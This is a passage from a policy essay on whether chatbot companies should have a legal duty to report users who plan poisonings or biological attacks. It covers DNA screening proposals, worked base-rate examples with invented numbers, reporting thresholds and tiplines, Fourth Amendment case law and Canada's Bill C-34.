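On 4 June 2026, seven weeks before the Journal's article, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. NSCEB (2026), the congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories when the letter came out, and more joined later. The signatories included the leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, two companies that make synthetic DNA.

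The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for sellers to check both sequences and customers before shipping an order, and to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that screening missed. The rules would cover manufacturers of machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. The signatories called the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed", but thought screening worthwhile whatever one believes about AI.

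*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the letter to the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February. The bill would require sellers to screen orders and customers but exempt clearly harmless material.

The letter does not propose that DNA companies tell the police about suspicious customers. Even if Congress adopted the whole proposal, a company could reject a worrying order and tell no one, as OpenAI reportedly did with the users it banned. The costs would also fall on DNA companies rather than on the AI companies whose leaders signed the letter. That doesn't make it a bad proposal, and some DNA companies want it, partly because those that screen orders now bear costs that their competitors avoid. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to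 the Honor System*, a DNA company executive who signed the letter argues that a rule without audits or consequences is no better than a voluntary guideline.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) goes further than the letter by including reports of suspicious orders in its design for mandatory screening. These reports would go to national contact points like those for explosives and money laundering. RAND estimates that mandatory screening would bring the EU net benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary guidance. Those figures depend heavily on guesses about rare disasters, and Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, partly funded the study. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either one because it reflects how easily a buyer can avoid companies that screen by going to those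 that don't.

### The four systems compared

| System | What prompts a report | Who receives it | Reports per year | Share that proves useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material (US, required) | A company becomes aware of suspected material, enticement or trafficking | NCMEC, then the police | 21.3 million in 2025 | 81–88% have enough information to act on; 0.25% are urgent |
| Suspicious bank transactions (US, required) | A bank suspects a crime or has reason to | FinCEN | 4.8 million in fiscal 2025 | At least 0.4%, counting only five FBI programs |
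| Explosives ingredients (EU, required) | A seller considers a purchase suspicious | National contact point | No EU-wide total available | Unknown |
| DNA orders (US, voluntary) | A company decides that an order is worrying | The FBI | No official total; one or two ever from companies that had reported | Unknown |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show that reports of abuse material are 200 times as useful as bank reports. They also leave out deterrence. The Institute for Progress gives the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. In cities that introduced it, fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thieves couldn't tell which, so car theft fell sharply. A reporting duty might likewise discourage some people from using a chatbot to plan a poisoning, though they could still use a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees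 the conversation.

### A worked example with invented numbers

People planning a poisoning or a biological attack must be far rarer among chatbot users than suspicious transactions are among bank transfers. When almost everyone is innocent, even a very accurate system will flag more innocent people than dangerous ones. The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are planning harm. Nobody knows the base rate for ChatGPT, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

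Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning harm. A classifier catches 90 of the 100. It wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the other users, which is about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 flagged users are planning harm.

Suppose human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. The company would report 72 people who are planning harm and 200 who are not, so about 26% of its reports would be true. Another 28 people planning harm would go unreported, 10 because the classifier missed them and 18 because reviewers dismissed the flags.

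The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. There is one planner for every 10 million other users. The classifier is 90,000 times as likely to flag a planner as anyone else (90% against 0.001%), so flagged users include 9 planners for every 1,000 others. Reviewers are 40 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one (80% against 2%), so after review there are 36 true reports for every 100 false ones.

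One real case in four would be a very good return for a detective, but police would also investigate 200 people who had done nothing. The assumption about reviewers may also be too generous, because judging a stranger's intentions from a chat is harder than checking facts. In the study by Acelas and colleagues, two experts checked facts such as a researcher's employer and whether the employer was on a sanctions list, and they got about 11% of the answers wrong even though they could search public records.

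The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 of the billion users were planning harm and nothing else changed, about 3% of the reports would be true. If 1,000 were, 78% would be true. The same system could therefore be excellent or nearly useless depending on how many users are planning harm, which the company cannot observe.

The example also covers only one check of each user. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10,000 new people every week, the company would send about 10,400 false reports a year even after human review. There would still be only 100 planners, so fewer than 1% of the year's reports could be true.

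### Moving the threshold

A company chooses the score at which its classifier flags a conversation. A lower threshold catches more planners and many more innocent people. Reviewers have a threshold too, since they can forward only the clearest cases or anything that worries them. The table, again with invented numbers, shows what might happen to the same billion users under different thresholds.

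| Setting | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier | 60 | 1,000 | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| Original example | 90 | 10,000 | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Loose classifier | 98 | 100,000 | 78 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Original classifier, nervous reviewers | 90 | 10,000 | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Original classifier, no review | 90 | 10,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

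The nervous reviewers in the fourth row keep 95% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones. The other reviewers behave as in the original example.

Replacing the strict classifier with the original one adds 24 planners and 180 innocent people to the reports, or 7.5 innocent people for each extra planner. Replacing the original with the loose classifier adds only six more planners and 1,800 more innocent people, or 300 for each extra planner. Someone who fears a pathogen that could kill thousands might accept even that ratio. It is much harder to justify for household poisonings, which most of the Journal's users seem to have been asking about.

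A strict threshold would catch Conversation B, in which the user names a victim and a day. A looser one would also catch A, in which the user repeatedly asks for a poison without stating a purpose. An even looser one would start to catch people like the virologist in C.

Companies can also flag innocent people by adding up weak signs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tests this with census data on 30,162 people. Its system flags anyone who has at least a set number of 15 ordinary attributes, such as being self-employed or working part-time. None of the people is a real target, so every flag is false, and the number of flags depends on how many matches the system requires. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it adds up a question about toxins, an angry message about a relative and a lot of late-night use. Each sign is common, and among a billion users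 many harmless people will have all three.

### Whether reports would overwhelm the police

If companies reported only people like those in the Journal's article, the police could cope. Suppose OpenAI had reported 900 users and each report had needed 20 hours of police work. That would be 18,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten investigators, shared among all the countries where the users lived. By comparison, the CyberTipline receives about 40 reports a minute on average, or 900 in less than half an hour, and the FBI alone arrested almost 6,000 people with links to bank reports in fiscal 2025.

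But the Journal's "hundreds" are cases one company noticed when it had no duty to report anyone. OpenAI made 126,597 legally required reports to NCMEC in half a year, compared with about 200 voluntary police referrals in a quarter. Abuse material is easier to recognize than a murder plan and probably much more common, so a duty to report threats would not produce nearly as many reports. Still, the NCMEC figure shows that OpenAI can send reports in very large numbers when it has to.

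The estimate is lower if a new duty increased OpenAI's referrals by 323%, as much as trafficking reports rose after the REPORT Act. The company would then make about 850 referrals a quarter, or 3,400 a year. Several companies together might send 10,000 a year, which would be a real burden for the police but a small addition to the reports they already receive.

A badly designed penalty could greatly increase the number of reports. Suppose failing to report a dangerous user costs a company $1 million and sending a report costs it $50 in staff time. The company would then save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous. In the worked example, a user flagged by the classifier has almost a 1 in 100 chance. Even the users whom the reviewers cleared have about a 1 in 550 chance, because 18 planners are among them. A company that cared only about the fine would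 report all 10,090 flagged users and would have no reason to pay for the review that made the reports useful. If it did this every week, it would send the police more than half a million reports a year.

Companies would have some reasons to report less. They might escape a fine for a missed case that never came to light, and they might lose customers if their chatbot reported people too readily. But banks also risk losing customers, and they still file millions of reports.

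## How a reporting duty could be designed, and the objections

A law that only fined companies for the dangerous users they missed would give them good reason to report almost everyone. Several published proposals work out parts of a more careful reporting duty. Van Dort (March 2026) would adapt the child-abuse reporting statute so that companies send serious threats to a national tipline, where experts would decide which ones the police should see. New York University's Center on Tech Policy would have each chatbot company write, publish and follow a policy on users who plan violence, according to *Between 988 and 911*, a short summary from the Social Science Research Council. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, wants courts to develop a narrow duty to warn, case by case. Of these proposals, de Mello Barreto's *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), an essay for the Institute for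 Law & AI published 16 months before the Journal's article, gives biological weapons the most attention.

### Who must report, and what they must know

California's SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models. That limit makes sense for reports about models, but a poisoner can use a small model, so a duty to report users fits better on the company that runs the chat service and has the record of the conversation. Even then, an app may know its customer's name while the model's developer sees only the text. In Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case, one account served more than a dozen customers, so a report naming the account holder could have sent the police to the wrong person.

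The law must also define what counts as knowing. The child-abuse statute applies once a company has actual knowledge of the material. Van Dort starts from that rule but proposes that companies report content "flagged by their algorithms", which is a much broader duty. A classifier flags many harmless people whom a human reviewer would clear. If the flag itself triggers the duty, the tipline's experts will have to review those cases, reading the private chats of many people who did nothing wrong. The NYU proposal relies on human review before a referral, as does *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), which sets out eight criteria for a justified referral.

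If a reporting duty depends on what employees know, a company has a reason to let fewer employees read conversations. De Mello Barreto points to WhatsApp, where default encryption prevents Meta from finding abuse material that it would otherwise have to report. Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness as a defense, but a court would consider it only after someone had been hurt and sued. A statute could discourage it earlier by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. It could also require companies to publish how many flagged conversations their staff read, so that outsiders would notice a sudden fall.

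### How serious and how close the threat must be

Van Dort and the NYU center would both keep the imminence requirement. If a weapon takes months to build, that requirement could delay the report until the user has done most of the work.

Cheon and colleagues propose a compromise in which a report would normally require an imminent threat and an identifiable target. They would allow an exception, published in advance, when a conversation shows concrete preparations and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. The exception would suit a planned shooting in which the user has bought a gun but not chosen a day. It works less well for a pathogen, because a beginner may not look capable of an attack until they have acquired the necessary skills. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, a stated intent and any real step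 toward the weapon should be enough to require a report, since investigators can then find out how capable the user is.

De Mello Barreto suggests that monitoring could be limited to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. Such a short list would spare most users, but it would leave out ordinary household poisons. A law could cover both biological weapons and poisons by applying Cheon and colleagues' standard to credible threats against anyone's life, whatever the method, and the looser test to weapons capable of mass killing.

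### Where the report goes and what it contains

A tipline can employ specialists whom a local police station cannot, such as a toxicologist who knows whether a recipe would work. But it adds a step before a report reaches the police, so if a user mentions an imminent date for an attack, such as next Saturday, the company should call the police directly and send the tipline a copy of the report.

The child-abuse statute that Van Dort uses as a model requires a report as soon as "reasonably possible". A fixed limit is easier to enforce, and several of the AI incident laws already use 24 hours when someone's life is in danger. A week would be reasonable for a threat that is months away, since reviewers could use the time to read the rest of the account. The period should begin when a reviewer concludes that the user is dangerous. If it began when the classifier flagged the user, companies would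 be tempted to report before reviewing the account.

Reports might also need to reach other AI companies. De Mello Barreto argues that a banned user can move to another model, and therefore wants a central system that alerts other developers. Such alerts might have hindered the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case, who sent sensitive requests to competing models. But someone wrongly suspected, such as a student, could lose access to every major chatbot without a police officer or judge ever having looked at the case.

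The child-abuse statute leaves most of a report's contents to the company, although Van Dort writes that it requires the complete communication. A law on threats should set a minimum. Cheon and colleagues would have companies send relevant excerpts and the information needed to identify the user, and the police would need legal process to obtain anything more. The excerpts should include the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI reportedly left out in the case of the Brazilian farmer. They should also be verbatim, because a summary can make a harmless experiment sound like an attack. The company would have to preserve the rest of the account in the meantime, as federal law already requires for a year after a child-abuse report.

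### Liability, notice and audit

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued in February that a clear threshold would protect companies as well as the public. In paNOW's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), he says that a company could answer any privacy complaint by saying it was following the law.

Protecting only the companies that report would encourage the defensive filing that banks are known for. The law should also protect a company that read a conversation carefully, decided in good faith not to report it and recorded its reasons. The NYU proposal takes this approach, requiring companies to make a good-faith effort to carry out their own policies. Canada's Bill C-34 offers similar protection through a due diligence defense, which DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes.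 The law would then penalize only companies that had no working process or that hid a case they believed was dangerous.

American banks may not tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, but Cheon and colleagues recommend that a chatbot company tell users it has reported them once the danger has passed, unless doing so would obstruct an investigation. They found no promise to do this in 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Without notice, a person whom the police quietly cleared would never learn that a company had sent their private messages to the government, and so could not complain that the company had been careless.

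In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws assume another person received the threat or could see it, so it is a separate legal question whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify. They propose that a judge review the case before prosecutors seek to punish a user for the contents of a referred chat. Prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of a different crime, such as making ricin.

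An outside audit would be most useful if it covered the cases a company did not report. Auditors could read a sample of the flagged conversations that the company's reviewers dismissed, with names removed, and judge whether the reviewers had applied the legal standard. The police would also need to tell them which reports had proved useful. C-34 would let Canada's new regulator give accredited researchers access to company data, which might make part of this possible.

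### Whether a company knows enough to report anyone

Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, that AI companies can judge the risk of violence only from fragments of language. Even health professionals who know a patient's history find violence hard to predict. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI knew only what was in Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats, while the police already knew about her mental-health crises and the guns in her home. Diab adds that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and that the guns' lawful owner had petitioned for their return after the police seized them.

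These facts can also support a reporting duty, because a report would have added the chats to what the police knew. A company can pass on a serious concern without predicting a crime.

Diab's argument about volume is harder to answer. The police have to gather the missing context for every ambiguous report, and Diab thinks an expert tipline would not solve this because it would have the same incomplete information. A tipline with access to police and medical records would have more context, but few people would want their chats sent to a body with that access. The objection is strong in Conversation A, where the user keeps asking for a poison without giving a purpose, but weak in Conversation B, where the user has said who the victim is and on what day.

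Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments work out with companies, police and health professionals. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the Canadian government voluntary assurances in early March. According to Diab, they included another review of past cases, which OpenAI's February letter had not promised. More than four months later, the Journal reported that OpenAI had told nobody about the users who asked for poisons and biological weapons. Either the review did not cover those users or it did not lead to a report, and OpenAI faces no penalty either way.

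Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that sending the police every possible suspicion is "just not workable", because the police don't have the capacity and many of the reports would concern behavior that isn't a problem. But she wants the police to investigate when a company has real concerns about people's safety, even if the threat is not imminent. She thinks lawmakers should consider a reporting provision, though she worries about how it would be drafted. She expects that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had.

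If she is right about that, a law might not have changed the decision about Van Rootselaar. It would still bind companies whose standards are looser or unpublished, and let outsiders check how reviewers apply the standard.

### Whether safer chatbots should come first

Owen and Hayes call mandatory reporting a "last-resort mechanism" that takes effect only when harm is imminent. They would rather have a regulator examine how companies design their chatbots, assess the risks and decide which cases to escalate. The ricin case supports their view, since a better safeguard would have withheld the instructions before anyone had to consider reporting.

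However, a refusal does not change what the user intends, and one statute can contain both kinds of duty. Owen and Hayes themselves say that the trade-off between safety and privacy cannot be a company's "unilateral call". Putting the wider duties first would also take longer. DLA Piper notes that C-34 leaves most of its details to later regulations and thinks the changes are probably several years away. A short law on credible threats could take effect much sooner.

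### Email, and how much discretion companies have

Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, thinks Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor their email and report on it. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says he sees no significant difference between that and monitoring a chatbot.

An email service carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes half of the conversation and may have helped the user plan a crime. Google also checks email for known images of child abuse and must report those it finds, so email is not entirely private either.

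Geist's comparison is more persuasive as a warning about how far a duty might extend. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on a law professors' blog, asks whether Alexa or Google should have to report information requests that seem aimed at harming someone. If ChatGPT had to report every question about poison, it would be hard to explain why a search engine could ignore the same question. A duty to report threats is easier to limit to chatbots, because people have little reason to tell a search engine that they plan to kill someone.

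Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that requiring companies to share information with the police would amplify concerns about privacy and surveillance. He said companies such as OpenAI already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and have great discretion over its use. He also doubts that the police have the expertise to evaluate much of what people type.

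Companies have wide discretion under the policies that Cheon and colleagues examined. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to other people, but its later privacy policy also allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property. Neither document makes clear which one prevails. Anthropic's terms leave the decision to its "sole discretion". A statute could narrow this discretion by listing the only grounds on which a company may approach the police on its own initiative. If lawmakers added a duty but left the existing discretion alone, Zajko's objection would still apply.

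### Why a duty to search is different

Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questions how far a government should be able to make private companies work for it. In the United States this is partly a constitutional question. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, so the police often need a warrant, but it does not restrict a private company acting on its own. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen.

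A company can lose this private status if the government makes it search or encourages it strongly enough to do so. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules on testing railroad workers for alcohol and drugs. Some of the rules only permitted railroads to test, but the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to those tests too, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted to share the results. The Court then upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure, so a search by an agent of the government can be lawful. But searching everyone's private chats for signs of crime would be much harder to defend than testing train crews.

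A duty to report what a company already knows is easier to defend in court than a duty to monitor users. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user who was arranging to abuse children in the Philippines, and federal law required them to report what they found. The Ninth Circuit still treated their searches as private. De Mello Barreto quotes its reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since the companies were free not to search. A chatbot law should therefore state that companies do not have to monitor their users. If it required monitoring, a defendant could ask a court to exclude the chats as the product of an illegal search, and prosecutors might lose their best evidence against someone who was planning a murder.

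A law might require a company to keep running its existing classifiers or to have a person read every flag. Neither rule mentions searching, but a court could decide that both compel it. This is a reason to address willful blindness through published figures and penalties for deliberate avoidance, rather than by telling companies how much to read.

It also matters who reads the chat first. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched email attachments to known abuse images and reported them without any employee opening the files. An investigator then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because the investigator had seen more than Google had. Other appeals courts have been more lenient, but those cases also involved matches with known files, which are far more reliable than a classifier's judgment about a conversation.

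A national tipline might be subject to the same limit. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated the nonprofit that receives child-abuse reports as a government body or agent. If companies sent chats that no employee had read to Van Dort's tipline, its experts might need a warrant to read them.

All of this assumes that users have a constitutional interest in the privacy of their chats. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, people generally have no such interest in information they give to a bank or phone company. But the Sixth Circuit protected email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and the Supreme Court protected records of a phone's location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). De Mello Barreto thinks chats could deserve similar protection because they can expose intimate thoughts directly.

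The same essay considers requiring companies to keep some records and letting the police obtain them only through legal process. The Supreme Court upheld a recordkeeping requirement for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). A similar rule for chatbot companies would suit Conversation A quite well, because the police have no good reason to visit the user now but would want the chats if one of the user's relatives were poisoned next year. The rule could cover only accounts that a company had banned for dangerous requests, and set a fixed date for deleting the records, to avoid creating a large new store of private material.

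Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable searches, and a government statement tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October 2026 lists it among the rights that Bill C-34 engages. The law firm Osler, in *Bill C-34 at a glance*, appears to read the bill as imposing no general duty to search for harmful content. But Luke Neilson, whose organization campaigns against the bill, argues that in practice a company cannot interrupt every user who expresses an intention to kill unless it monitors every conversation. He makes this argument in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece for the Epoch Times. He is right that software would have to check each message. However, a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, and a check that only interrupts the chat is less intrusive than one that sends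 it to an employee.

### Lawful questions and scientific work

Asking how ricin kills people is legal, and the First Amendment generally protects both asking the question and reading the answer, though it does not protect true threats. A reporting duty would not punish anyone for asking, but people who expect a visit from the police may stop asking.

Cheon and colleagues cite studies showing that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might attract official attention. They acknowledge that this is evidence only by analogy. Snowden revealed secret collection on a huge scale, whereas a narrow duty would work under a published rule. But people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine, so they may have more to hold back. Another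 cited study found that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend directing users who may harm themselves to crisis support or emergency services rather than referring them to the police.

A well-drafted law might reduce this fear. Companies can already report users under criteria the users cannot read in full, and with a published threshold users would at least know what is safe to say. Neilson expects the reverse in Canada, where he thinks vague obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies report people out of caution. As introduced, C-34 would not fine a company merely for failing to call the police, but his warning would apply to any law that did.

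Altman has compared conversations with AI to those with a therapist, which the law keeps confidential. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, replies in the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that therapy is not necessarily confidential when harm is pending. By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and another 17 permit it. If chats had the same protection as therapy, a company in most states would have to act on a serious threat against an identifiable person.

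Making companies publish their policies raises its own free speech problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. A company could challenge a duty to publish its threshold for calling the police on the same ground, although that threshold is less a matter of opinion than how a company defines hate speech.

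Scientists would be more likely to be reported than most users, because their ordinary questions look dangerous. A virologist who thinks a question about how a virus spreads could reach the FBI might leave out details, use a worse tool or drop the subject. Foreign researchers would have particular reason to worry if an inquiry could affect their visas.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes classifying the model's output by risk and checking whether the user has the verification needed for that category. A verified virologist would get the answer and an unverified one would not, and neither would need to be reported. The title is too optimistic, because all five of Anthropic's biology cases involved working scientists, and an employer's confirmation that someone has a job doesn't reveal what their research is for. Verified scientists should be exempt from reports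 about their questions, but not from reports about threats.

### Moving to models that no company monitors

A user who fears being reported can switch to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights so that anyone can run it. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company sees the conversation. De Mello Barreto adds that AI companies could themselves stop seeing conversations, by running models on users' devices or using encryption that lets a model work on text the company cannot read. Some users already switch. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar said she would use another AI tool.

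If a reporting duty pushed users from the best commercial models to weaker ones, the effect would depend on the weapon. A poisoner could learn enough from a modest model or a library book. Someone trying to build a pathogen weapon would probably need help for much longer, so using a weaker model would be a real setback. That setback may not last, because open-weight models keep improving. A law could also cover cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers and can see the conversations, but it could not cover models run on private computers.

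Many people who threaten violence are not careful. The ricin user and the woman in Florida both typed their threats into services whose operators could read them. Anyone cautious enough to switch because of a new law already has reason to, since OpenAI and Anthropic both make referrals voluntarily. A narrow duty would therefore probably drive away few more people. A broad one could also drive curious students and novelists to models that may have no safeguards.

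### A narrow duty and a broad one

A narrow law could apply when an employee has read a conversation and believes the user intends to kill or seriously injure someone. The threat would have to be imminent, or the user would have to have begun preparing. For a weapon capable of mass killing, intent and any real step would be enough. The company would have to tell the police within 24 hours if the attack may be close, and otherwise tell an expert tipline within a week.

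A broad law might require a company to report every request its systems flag as seeking instructions for a poison or biological weapon, whatever the user's purpose.

| Conversation | Narrow duty | Broad duty |
|---|---|---|
| A: repeated requests for a poison, no purpose given | No report; the company could have to preserve a banned user's chats | Report |
| B: a named victim and a chosen day | Report to the police or the tipline, depending on how close the day is | Report |
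| C: a self-described virologist with a dual-use question | No report; the company can verify the user before answering | Report, unless the law exempts verified scientists |

The narrow law would miss the user in A even if that person were a poisoner. It could also miss people who write about violence at length without revealing a plan. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent. Published accounts of Van Rootselaar's chats suggest that a reviewer applying the narrow law could have decided she was not preparing an attack.

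The broad law would have given the authorities the names of nearly everyone in the Journal's account, including anyone who was only curious or testing the chatbot. It would also report B to them, but in the same form as A and C, so an official would have to notice the victim's name among all the reports before the chosen day.
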